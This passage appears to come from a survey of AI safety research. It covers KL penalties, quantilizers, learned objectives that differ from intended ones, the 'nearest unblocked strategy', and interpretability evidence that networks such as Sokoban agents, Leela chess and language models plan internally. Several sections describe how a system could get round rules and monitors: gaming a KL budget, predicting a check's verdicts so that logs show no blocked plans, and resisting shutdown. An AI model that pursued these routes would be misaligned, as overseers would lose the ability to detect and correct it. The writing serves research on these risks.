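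How well a KL penalty works also depends on the kinds of errors in the reward. Suppose a response has a base probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of a million. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds only about 0.006 nats of KL divergence but nearly 1,000 to the average reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves more generally that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies with almost no KL divergence get a very high reward without being any more useful. The penalty can work when large errors are much rarer and are unrelated to the true quality of the response.

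### Penalties measured against an imitator

A learned imitator rarely gives any action a probability of exactly zero. Suppose people would never take a certain action, but a network that imitates them gives it a probability of one in a million because it has too little data to rule the action out. This is still a nearly perfect imitation. But a system can raise that probability to one half with a KL divergence of only 6.2 nats from the network, even though its KL divergence from the people would be infinite.

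KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Training an imitator keeps KL(people ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(system ‖ imitator) small. Together, these don't guarantee that KL(system ‖ people) is small, which safety requires.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap can be serious even for an ideal imitator. Theirs considers every computer program that might describe how people act. It gives shorter programs more weight (each extra bit halves the weight), discards those that don't fit the data and averages the predictions of the rest. Let E be an event that has never happened before, and U the reward that the system maximizes. Once E occurs, there is a policy with nearly the highest possible expected reward, as the imitator predicts it, for which

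KL(system ‖ imitator) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(t) + d, in bits

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. The number t is the search's target reward, and d is a constant that accounts for the search's code.

The proof takes any program that describes human behaviour and constructs a twin. The twin acts exactly like the original until E happens, then searches for a policy with high reward and follows it. (The two programs in the maze likewise agreed on every move until a wall went up.) The twin's program is longer only by the number of bits on the right-hand side. Since E has never happened, all the data fit both programs equally well, so no amount of training reduces the twin's weight relative to the original. The imitator must therefore assign some probability to people maximizing reward after E. A system that starts maximizing reward after E is penalized once, for the switch,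 because the imitator then predicts the same behaviour.

If the extra code took 1,000 bits, the switch would use about 693 nats. That is a lot for a single conversation, but over a million tokens of use it averages 0.0007 nats per token. More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows with the data more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

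They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation, and a second system, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote the teacher's. The teacher's reward was higher the more positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral also served as the base policy, and the teacher had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. (They had first tried an ordinary penalty, but it was either too weak to matter or so strong that the teacher learned nothing.)

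With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns, after which Mixtral predicted more empty replies. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more of them. With 10 nats, it learned this behavior only partly. A language model acting as judge preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat teacher in 85%.

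A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. They also found that longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as high a proportion of empty replies, so they advise developers to watch the total KL, not the average per token.

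The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a system can push an imitator into a simple pattern unlike human behavior, and stay there, while diverging little from the imitator's predictions. It doesn't show a system waiting for a new event and then pursuing reward by a dangerous plan, and Cohen and colleagues say the models they used were too weak for that. The theorem's ideal imitator is also impossible to build, because no computer can consider every program.

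### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the KL divergence against a more pessimistic imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) had described one that keeps several credible models of a person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

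| | Go left | Go right | Jump | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Model 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Model 3 | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| Average of the models | 60% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

An imitator that averages the models gives jumping a 7% probability, which a reward-seeking system can amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives it zero probability, because two credible models do. As long as a correct model of the person is among those it keeps, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is then within the same budget of the person.

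The 2022 paper tests the imitator on a made-up travel agency with three clients, who leave if their restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator had to find the right model of the agent who advises them among about half a million possibilities. Over 32,768 time steps, it requested help about 487 times on average, which was roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

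The proved guarantee is far weaker than this result. The theorem guarantees only that the cubed probabilities of asking for help, summed over all time, stay below a fixed number. For the travel agency, that number is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all models start with equal weight. Requests for help must eventually become rare, but the theorem puts no useful limit on how long this takes.

A person must also be available to answer, and the system sometimes has to wait instead of acting. The designers have to include a correct model of the person from the start, which is unrealistic for real people. Nobody knows how to build a practical version for large networks. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the set of models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.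 If every network had learned the same hidden response to the same trigger, they would agree, and the imitator would not ask the person.

### Choosing q and training a planner

Taylor's bound doesn't determine how large q should be. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, has proposed deriving q from how reliable the system's value estimates are. Developers would test the estimates on ordinary plans not used in training. Standard statistics would then give a generalization bound, an upper limit on the average error for plans of that kind.

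Taylor had already worked out a simpler version. Suppose the estimates for the building manager's plans are too high by at most 0.5 percentage points on average. A quantilizer can multiply this average by at most 1/q, so the average overestimate is at most 0.5/q points. Subtracting this from the average estimated saving gives a guaranteed minimum for the average saving.

| q | Estimated saving | Largest average overestimate | Guaranteed saving |
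|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 6.5% | 0.5 | 6.0% |
| 0.1 | 25.1% | 5 | 20.1% |
| 0.01 | 25.8% | 50 | −24% |
| 0.001 | 32.5% | 500 | −468% |

Of these settings, q = 0.1 has the best guarantee. With more accurate estimates, a smaller q would be worthwhile, so the system would optimize harder only as its estimates improved. In Gillen's fuller version, the system has a range of possible values for each plan instead of a single estimate. The best rule is then sometimes stricter than a quantilizer because it also drops the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are least certain.

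However, the error limit has to be right, and rare errors are hard to measure. The manager would tamper with the meter one time in 10,000, so a test on 1,000 ordinary plans has a 90% chance of containing no tampering, which could make the estimates look far more reliable than they are. Developers will also be tempted to make q a little smaller than the calculation allows, since a smaller q never lowers the estimated value.

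Sampling becomes too slow when q is very small. With q at one in a million, a system would have to draw about a million plans for each decision, so a capable system would need a planner that searches for good plans directly. Gillen suggests training a network to do this with an objective that rewards soft optimization, meaning optimization that stops short of the single best plan. The planner would maximize

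E[log L(plan)] − KL(planner ‖ base policy)

where L is close to one for plans above the quantilizer's cutoff and close to zero for plans below it. This has the same form as the KL objective for language models, but log L can never rise above zero, so an absurdly high estimate earns no more than a good one. The planner could build a plan piece by piece, choosing each piece in light of the earlier ones so that the limit still applies to the plan as a whole.

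No established method for this exists yet. An author in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, told a reader that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Gillen's objective also scores only the plans the network outputs, so a planner could find the single best plan internally, randomize its output in the right proportions, and score just as well as one whose search was soft throughout.

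## The case that internal search undermines rules on actions

If a system searches for the plan that scores best, and harmful plans score well, it will tend to find whichever harmful plans a rule still permits. This argument combines the work of Hubinger and colleagues on what training produces with an older line of thought from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has four steps:

1. Training can produce a network that searches through plans.
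2. The network's learned objective, by which it ranks those plans, may differ from what its developers intended.
3. A rule on actions removes some plans and leaves the search to rank the rest.
4. The network therefore carries out the plan that scores best under its learned objective among all those the rule permits, including any harmful plans that the rule permits by mistake.

The danger depends on how harmful plans score. If they score badly, the search will pass over the gaps in the rule.

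### Why a learned objective can differ from the intended one

Hubinger and colleagues describe the relation between the developers' objective and the learned one as one maximization inside another. Training picks the weights θ that maximize

E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ is the policy π that maximizes E[O_learned(π | θ)]

Here O_base is the developers' score and O_learned is the learned objective. The learned objective affects training only through the policy it produces, and only in situations that come up during training. Two objectives that produce the same behaviour in those situations get the same score.

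Suppose developers train a network to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. A network that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things will earn the same reward. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, the second network may navigate to the furniture just as skilfully.

Training can fail to select between two objectives even when the training data contain enough information to tell them apart. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But a network that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so training favours neither.

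Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons to expect a network to learn the wrong objective. Many more wrong objectives than right ones fit the training data, and some of the wrong ones are simpler. Pursuing a proxy for the right objective can also take less computation. For example, evolution selected people for reproduction, but a child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts, without having to work out that an injury might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later.

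Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that more data and computing power will tend to correct a system's predictions but not its aims. They make this point in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two systems that become very good at predicting the colour of the sky will agree, because they are predicting the same sky, but two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled and want opposite results.

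This shows that a competent network can have the wrong objective, but not that training usually produces such networks. Hubinger and colleagues say that no complete theory of this exists. They think a network might first learn to pursue stand-ins for the intended objective and later pursue the objective itself.

### Nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky uses the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for what happens when developers forbid the plan a search ranks highest. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains in its entry of that name that if developers add a penalty to rule out plan X, the new best plan may be one very similar to X that just avoids the penalty.

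The entry describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalize that, so it switches to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new one. After they penalize all forced drugging by the AI, it plans to build a separate machine to drug people, then to pay people to do it, and eventually to run an advertising campaign for heroin. The programmers penalize each of these plans too, and the AI goes back to helping with the garbage. It appears to behave well until it is so capable that nobody can edit it, and it finds a way to alter people's brains directly.

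The AI behaves well after the last patch because the best plan it can then find is harmless. The problem returns when it can find more plans, so tests of the patched system are weak evidence of how a more capable version will behave.

Arbital lists three conditions for the problem. The system must be running a search in which whatever made the forbidden plan attractive can also make a similar plan attractive. The domain must be too complicated for anyone to describe all the plans close to the forbidden one. And the developers must be unable to define exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because if a program may not play in the centre, one can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess programs avoid the problem because they have an exact definition of winning. But if a poor chess program kept moving its queen to the right edge of the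 board for some strange reason, forbidding that might well make it move the queen to the left edge.

Human behaviour provides some evidence. When a government bans a profitable scheme, businesses often move to a similar one that is barely legal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this tendency to work around rules comes with being good at solving problems. In a passage reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), they write that solving hard problems means getting around obstacles, and that a programmer's safeguards are obstacles whenever they make a goal harder to reach.

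Arbital's remedy is to let an AI use only strategies on a conservative approved list, rather than any strategy that isn't forbidden. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues already works this way, since it allows only actions certain to lead to another safe state. So the nearest unblocked strategy problem counts against lists of prohibitions, but not against every rule on actions.

In the comments on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a design of the form "maximize X, but not by these bad methods" looked doomed, though he doubted that reasonable people would build one. Yudkowsky suggested that they actually disagreed about whether advanced systems would maximize anything over a wide range of options. He thought such systems would, even if their designers tried to avoid it. Learned search makes Christiano's reply less reassuring, because training could produce a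 maximizer that nobody decided to build.

### A thousand plans and one check

Suppose a system has 1,000 possible plans for a task, and the 100 harmful ones score higher than all the others under its learned objective. A check passes every harmless plan and has an independent 1% chance of missing each harmful one. All 900 harmless plans pass, along with one harmful plan on average.

A system that picks a passing plan at random will choose a harmful one about one time in 901, or 0.1% of the time. A system that picks the best passing plan will choose a harmful one whenever at least one has passed, which has a probability of

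1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The table shows how the results change with the number of plans when the harmful share is fixed at a tenth. It also includes a quantilizer with q = 0.1, which picks at random from the top tenth of the passing plans.

| Plans | Harmful plans | Random passing plan is harmful | Quantilizer's plan is harmful | Best passing plan is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
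| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | more than 99.99% |

A wider search makes the same check much less useful for a system that takes the best plan, but hardly affects the other two systems. If there are 100 harmful plans, the check must miss no more than about one harmful plan in 100,000 to keep the chance that the best passing plan is harmful to 0.1%.

These figures depend on harmful plans scoring highest. If a plan's score were unrelated to its harmfulness, the best passing plan would be no more dangerous than a random one. If all the harmless plans scored higher than the harmful ones, taking the best plan would be safer than choosing at random, because the system would never do harm.

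The figure of 63% depends on the check making independent errors on each harmful plan. If the check instead has a single blind spot, so that one time in a hundred it misses all 100 harmful plans and otherwise it misses none, the best passing plan is harmful only 1% of the time. A real check probably falls somewhere in between, since it is likely to make the same mistake on similar plans.

### Why it matters that the search is internal

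An ordinary planning program outside the network that ranked the same 1,000 plans and took the best one that passed would also choose a harmful plan 63% of the time. But its engineers could count the plans, stop the search after the first ten, or replace it with a quantilizer. They could also read the scoring formula and correct it when they saw harmful plans at the top. Nobody can yet do these things reliably for a search inside a network.

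An internal search can also hide how many plans it has rejected. If the network instead submitted its plans one at a time, starting with the best, the check would block about 63 on average before a harmful one got through or the harmful ones ran out. An operator reading the log would have plenty of warning. Shutting the system down after the first block would reduce the risk to 1%, and after the third, to about 3%.

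But if the network can predict the check's verdicts, it can drop the plans that the check would block and submit only the best of the rest. With perfect predictions, the check never blocks anything, so the log shows no blocked plans, and the risk is 63% again. Perfect prediction is a strong assumption, because the network would have to predict the check's mistakes as well as its usual verdicts. Training against the same check would give the network a chance to learn both.

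An internal search may become more thorough without anyone noticing. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that can reach its objective by a simple, harmless strategy or by a complicated, harmful one. At first it finds only the simple strategy, so it behaves well. Once it has run long enough to find the complicated one, it stops behaving well, although its objective hasn't changed.

### Is a gap the fault of the rule?

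A defender of shields can answer that the 1% miss rate is a fault in the check, and that the search only reveals it. If the check missed nothing, every percentage in the table would be zero. The shield that keeps the cart from the cliff has no such fault, so a search can't find an unsafe action that it allows.

This is correct, but how good a rule has to be depends on how the system picks its plans. A check that misses 1% of harmful plans may be good enough for a system that picks at random, but it is useless for one that compares 10,000 plans and takes the best. Developers who measure how a check performs on ordinary proposals will therefore overestimate how well it will work against a search. And outside simple domains like the cart's track, nobody can be sure that a rule has no gaps left.

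Yudkowsky also objects to depending on a perfect rule. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that developers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them, even if they expect it to find nothing. If they disconnect an AI from the internet because it would otherwise misuse the connection, they are betting that they have thought of every route it might find. The entry still recommends disconnecting it, but only as a fallback, just as nuclear plants have containment buildings even though they are designed not to melt down.

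How to follow this principle is a major open problem, according to Arbital, because useful searches tend to include unwanted ones. A capable system that looks for ways to fetch coffee might also look for ways to avoid being shut down, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Soares argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that rules on what the network is allowed to think could also have gaps.

One suggestion is to put a safeguard into the objective itself. A reply in the online discussion *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* suggests that an AI could distrust any plan whose estimated value is above some threshold and ask people about it. This would help when a harmful plan has an absurdly high estimate. But designers can add such a safeguard directly only to an objective they write themselves, not to a learned one.

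### Does training favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be more likely when tasks are varied. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the range of options. Training supplies P bits in total. The network can supply another x bits by searching each time it runs, but training has to spend f(x) bits to make it capable of this. If there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, the total for each one is

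(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose a network faces N kinds of situation, and each bit of search takes 50 bits of training. That search adds one bit in every kind of situation. If the same 50 bits of training went into responses tuned to each kind of situation instead, they would add only 50/N bits in each. Search therefore adds more when N is greater than 50.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that a response that works in one kind of situation is useless in another. But a driver who has learned to brake for pedestrians doesn't need a separate policy for each street. The more situations have in common, the wider the range of them needed to make search worthwhile.

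Limited memory can also favour search, since a short search program can replace a long table of stored answers. If training favours compact solutions, it might even produce a network that can solve all mazes after training on only one.

A shortage of computation at run time makes internal search less likely. Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that many networks of the time were probably collections of finely tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it. A network can search more if it can store intermediate results and return to them. Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer can do this, though people can read at least the written part.

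Penalizing computation time should discourage search, but Hubinger and colleagues warn that it could make any search that still arises more dangerous. The penalty could favour using a crude stand-in for what the developers want, because working out what they actually want may take longer.

Sceptics think the argument from memory confuses a program that is short to write with one that takes few steps and little memory to run. A human programmer often writes a search because it is short and the programmer's time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, adjusts the weights of a network of fixed size, so a shorter program has little advantage. A search would use steps and memory that could go into better direct responses, so sceptics expect training to produce something more like a very elaborate thermostat, which responds directly to its inputs.

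Gradient descent may also have trouble producing a search algorithm, even when one would be useful. It improves a network in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues note that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before the algorithm helps.

However, a network that often faces new problems cannot have a stored answer for each one. Some researchers therefore expect networks to combine learned heuristics, which suggest a few promising options, with a short search that compares them. Human experts seem to work this way, and may compare only a few dozen possibilities.

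A mixture could still undermine a check. Suppose that heuristics bring up only 20 of the thousand plans, all of them harmful, and the network takes the best one that passes. At least one will pass

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of the time. If the network doesn't search at all and its heuristics always lead to the same harmful plan, that plan will pass 1% of the time. When it is blocked, the network has no second plan to try, unless training has also taught it how to respond to a block.

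In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares expects powerful AIs to behave as if they care about outcomes, because developers are trying to build systems that can achieve very specific results over long periods, such as a cure for cancer. Soares's own argument is about behavior and doesn't depend on a particular mechanism inside the network. If Soares is right, a weak rule could fail even against a system that does no internal search.

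In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately offered theory instead of examples. They expected learned search to appear mainly in more advanced systems, and thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was searching.

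## Evidence that trained networks plan internally

The clearest evidence of internal planning comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a network can only output one of four moves (up, down, left or right). The player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there and the puzzle can't be solved. Playing well requires thinking many moves ahead.

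Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, trained a network to play games like this without building in any planning algorithm. "Model-free" means that the network has no separate model of the game's rules in which to try out moves. Each layer in its stack holds a list of numbers for every square of the board, and updates a square's numbers using the previous numbers for that square and its neighbours. The version that later researchers studied runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries the numbers over to the next move. It therefore has room to keep a plan, but its design doesn't require it to make one.

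The trained network behaves as if it plans, since it solves more levels when given extra time to think. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that its success rate rises by 4.7% if it processes the opening position ten times before moving. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the benefit of thinking time appears within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit then keeps growing on hard levels but shrinks on medium ones, perhaps because the network learns to solve those without the extra time.

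But thinking time could also help a network that doesn't plan, for example by letting information about distant squares spread across the board. Researchers have to look at the activations to tell these explanations apart.

### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues began with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe had to tell from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Another had to tell in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also answer "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square. Writing g for these numbers, it gives each possible answer k a score

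score(k) = w_k · g

and picks the answer with the highest score. The w's are weights that the probe learns. With five possible answers, a probe has only 160 of them, and it sees a single square, so it can hardly solve the puzzle by itself.

These probes did far better than similar probes given the board instead of the activations. When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing arrow.

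A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it as a plan. In the maze, for example, the robot's current square determines its whole route. An investigator could therefore train a probe to predict the route from the table program's record of that square, even though the program does no planning.

Bush and colleagues therefore looked at how the apparent plans develop. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. The probes' predictions of the agent's later actions improved over these passes, as expected if the network was still forming a plan.

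In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. In others, the network changed which box would go to which target. It also revised its plans when walls appeared or disappeared, the test that distinguished the two maze programs. These are selected examples, so they show that the network can revise a plan but not how often it does.

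### Changing the plan

If the activations really are a plan, changing them should change what the agent does. Bush and colleagues tested this with interventions, which are changes made directly to a network's activations. They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. On the squares of the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations. On the first square of the long route, they added the weights for the direction the agent would need. In each case the new activations were

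g′ = g + w_k

An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In one set of levels the agent had to take the long route itself, and in the other it had to push a box along it. The control used the same procedure with random weights of about the same size.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
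| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random weights sent the agent or the box the long way about 30% of the time in five of the six comparisons, so some of the effect may come from simply disturbing the activations along the short route. The results with random weights also varied a lot between repetitions. Still, the probe's weights worked much better in every layer, and the agent completed a whole detour it would not normally take. The evidence is weakest for boxes in the first layer.

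Bush and colleagues also tracked when the plans appeared in training by saving a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million. Copies with more readable plans tended to gain more from thinking time. The researchers found evidence of planning in a network that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man, and in one of a different design that plays Sokoban.

### How the Sokoban network searches

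Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the algorithm in another trained copy of the network and found that the plan can be read without a probe. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square on the board. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board, and 59 of the 96 channels hold parts of the plan. In a channel for "right", for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

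The network builds and revises its plans in four ways:

1. It marks a few squares around the boxes, the agent and the targets as the beginnings of possible paths.
2. It extends these paths square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights that continue a path straight ahead are larger than those that make it turn, so paths turn mainly when they can't go straight.
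3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. An alternative path can then take its place.
4. If several directions compete on the same square, each weakens the others until the strongest one is left.

Suppose a box on square 1 of a straight corridor has to reach a target on square 6. The agent must push it to the right from each of squares 1 to 5. In a simplified version of the algorithm, where paths grow by one square per pass, the channel for "right" would fill up as follows:

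| Pass | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | – | – | – | right |
| 1 | right | right | – | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right | right |

The two ends meet after two passes, whereas a search that started only from the box would need four. If there were a wall on square 4, the agent could not push the box right from square 3. Square 3 would get a negative value, which would spread back to squares 2 and 1, and the agent could then choose another direction on square 1.

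To check that the plan is in these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps, leaving only what the network could recompute from its latest view of the board. Erasing the 59 path channels this way lowered the network's success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

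They also tested how routes compete in a level with two equally good ones. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but when they removed the connections between the channels for "down" and "right", both stayed active. This network does search in the sense used here, because it forms several candidate plans, compares them and acts on the winner.

Knowing the algorithm also showed the researchers that the earlier probes had a flaw: they had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. When the researchers tried to make the agent take a different move by changing its plan for its own movement, they succeeded 53% of the time by changing the path channels, but only 21% of the time by using a probe's weights. For box movements the difference was much smaller, 86% against 83%.

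### Looking ahead in chess

The Sokoban network can run through its layers repeatedly, which suits a step-by-step search. A transformer passes each input through its layers only once, so it might rely more on stored patterns. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine.

Leela normally combines a transformer with an ordinary search program. Jenner and colleagues studied only the transformer, which processes a position once and gives a probability for every legal move. Without the search program, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. Its training data came from searches run by an earlier version of the engine, so it might have learned to recall good moves without looking ahead.

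"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" (Jenner et al., 2024) tests whether the chess network Leela looks ahead. It uses about 22,500 puzzles, filtered from 900,000, that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has a single winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and a follow-up move by the first player. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the first move should depend on information about the follow-up move.

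Leela has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes this testable. Jenner and colleagues changed each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered position, a technique called activation patching. If the replacement makes Leela much less likely to choose the winning move, Leela must have been using information from that square.

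In layer 10 of 15, the square where the follow-up move would land turned out to be unusually important. Patching it lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. For a move that originally had a probability of 50%, the new probability would be

1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 13%

For comparison, the researchers picked the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the square they had altered and the landing squares of the first and follow-up moves. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 37%.

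They also found how some of this information travels. A transformer's attention heads move information between positions, which here are squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the follow-up move to that of the first move. This is one of about 1.5 million such links in the network, and a single number gives its strength. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's 4,095 other links to zero had a much smaller effect.

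Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. The researchers blocked the ones that would carry information about what the piece could do after the follow-up move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. A probe identified the follow-up move with 92% accuracy. A probe on a randomly initialized copy of Leela was only 15% accurate, even at identifying just the landing square.

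These experiments show that Leela looks ahead along one line of play, but they did not test whether it compares several lines. The puzzles were also unusual. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether Leela compares alternative lines of play. Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves roughly equal probability, then patched the activations at the square where the follow-up to one of those moves would land. This often made Leela more likely to play the other first move, as expected if the network compares the two continuations. Cruz also found that Leela uses some information about moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the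 signal from the seventh was weak.

However, the results depended a lot on the type of position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. It also mattered more when checkmate was near. A network with a large collection of tactical patterns might show the same dependence, and Cruz could not rule out that Leela relies on sophisticated pattern matching. The case for search is stronger in the Sokoban network, where Taufeeque and colleagues could trace how the weights extend and compare plans. In Leela, researchers have located some of the information about future moves and shown that it affects the choice of move, but they do not know the full procedure that produces it.

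### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token at a time, but some texts are hard to write without thinking ahead. The second line of a rhyming couplet, for example, has to make sense and end with the right sound. A writer who doesn't think about the rhyme until the last word may find that no rhyming word fits.

Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to write without much forethought and find a rhyme at the end. Instead, they found features for "rabbit" that were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. (A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept. Researchers find features by training a second network to break activations down into such patterns.)

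When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. This changed the middle of the line as well as the rhyming word. The researchers also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the second line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time.

This is good evidence of planning, but only from one model. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) note in *What's the Plan?* that it comes from a small number of examples and that outsiders can't repeat the experiment, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. Later studies therefore used open models.

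*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning). The same representation must also cause it to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). For example, a model that has just read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" later. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was called, so this example meets only the first condition.

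The researchers tested models from the Qwen-3 family with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model had to continue a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose correctly between "a" and "an", the model must already represent the word that follows, "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct.

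Another task described a group of animals, some of which left, and the model had to continue "Now there" with "is" or "are". Models with 8 billion parameters or more succeeded every time. The smaller ones could do the subtraction but produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", which suggests they didn't use the answer early enough. In a Spanish version of the article task, no model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time.

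Hanna and Ameisen also changed the features for the planned word. Removing these features made models less likely to choose "an" when it was correct. Making them five times as strong fixed many errors, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, while strengthening random features did not help.

The feature for "accountant" seems to make "an" more likely through an intermediate step, in which the planned word activates features that favour the right article. Changing the "accountant" feature had a much weaker effect when all the other features were kept fixed. If the feature made "an" more likely directly, without any planning, keeping the others fixed should have made little difference.

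Couplets were harder, and the largest Qwen-3 model found a correct rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. They then tested for backward planning, which would mean that the model wrote the second line to lead up to the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written under the intervention, and had the model complete both with the intervention still active. It found the new rhyme about equally often for both lines, so they concluded that there was little backward planning. The models seemed mostly to look up the required sound near the end of the line, though some had features that prepared short phrases such as "in the night".

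### How much do small models plan?

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they measured the average difference between a model's activations after lines ending in one rhyme and after lines ending in the other. They added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. This usually changed the rhyme in the second line.

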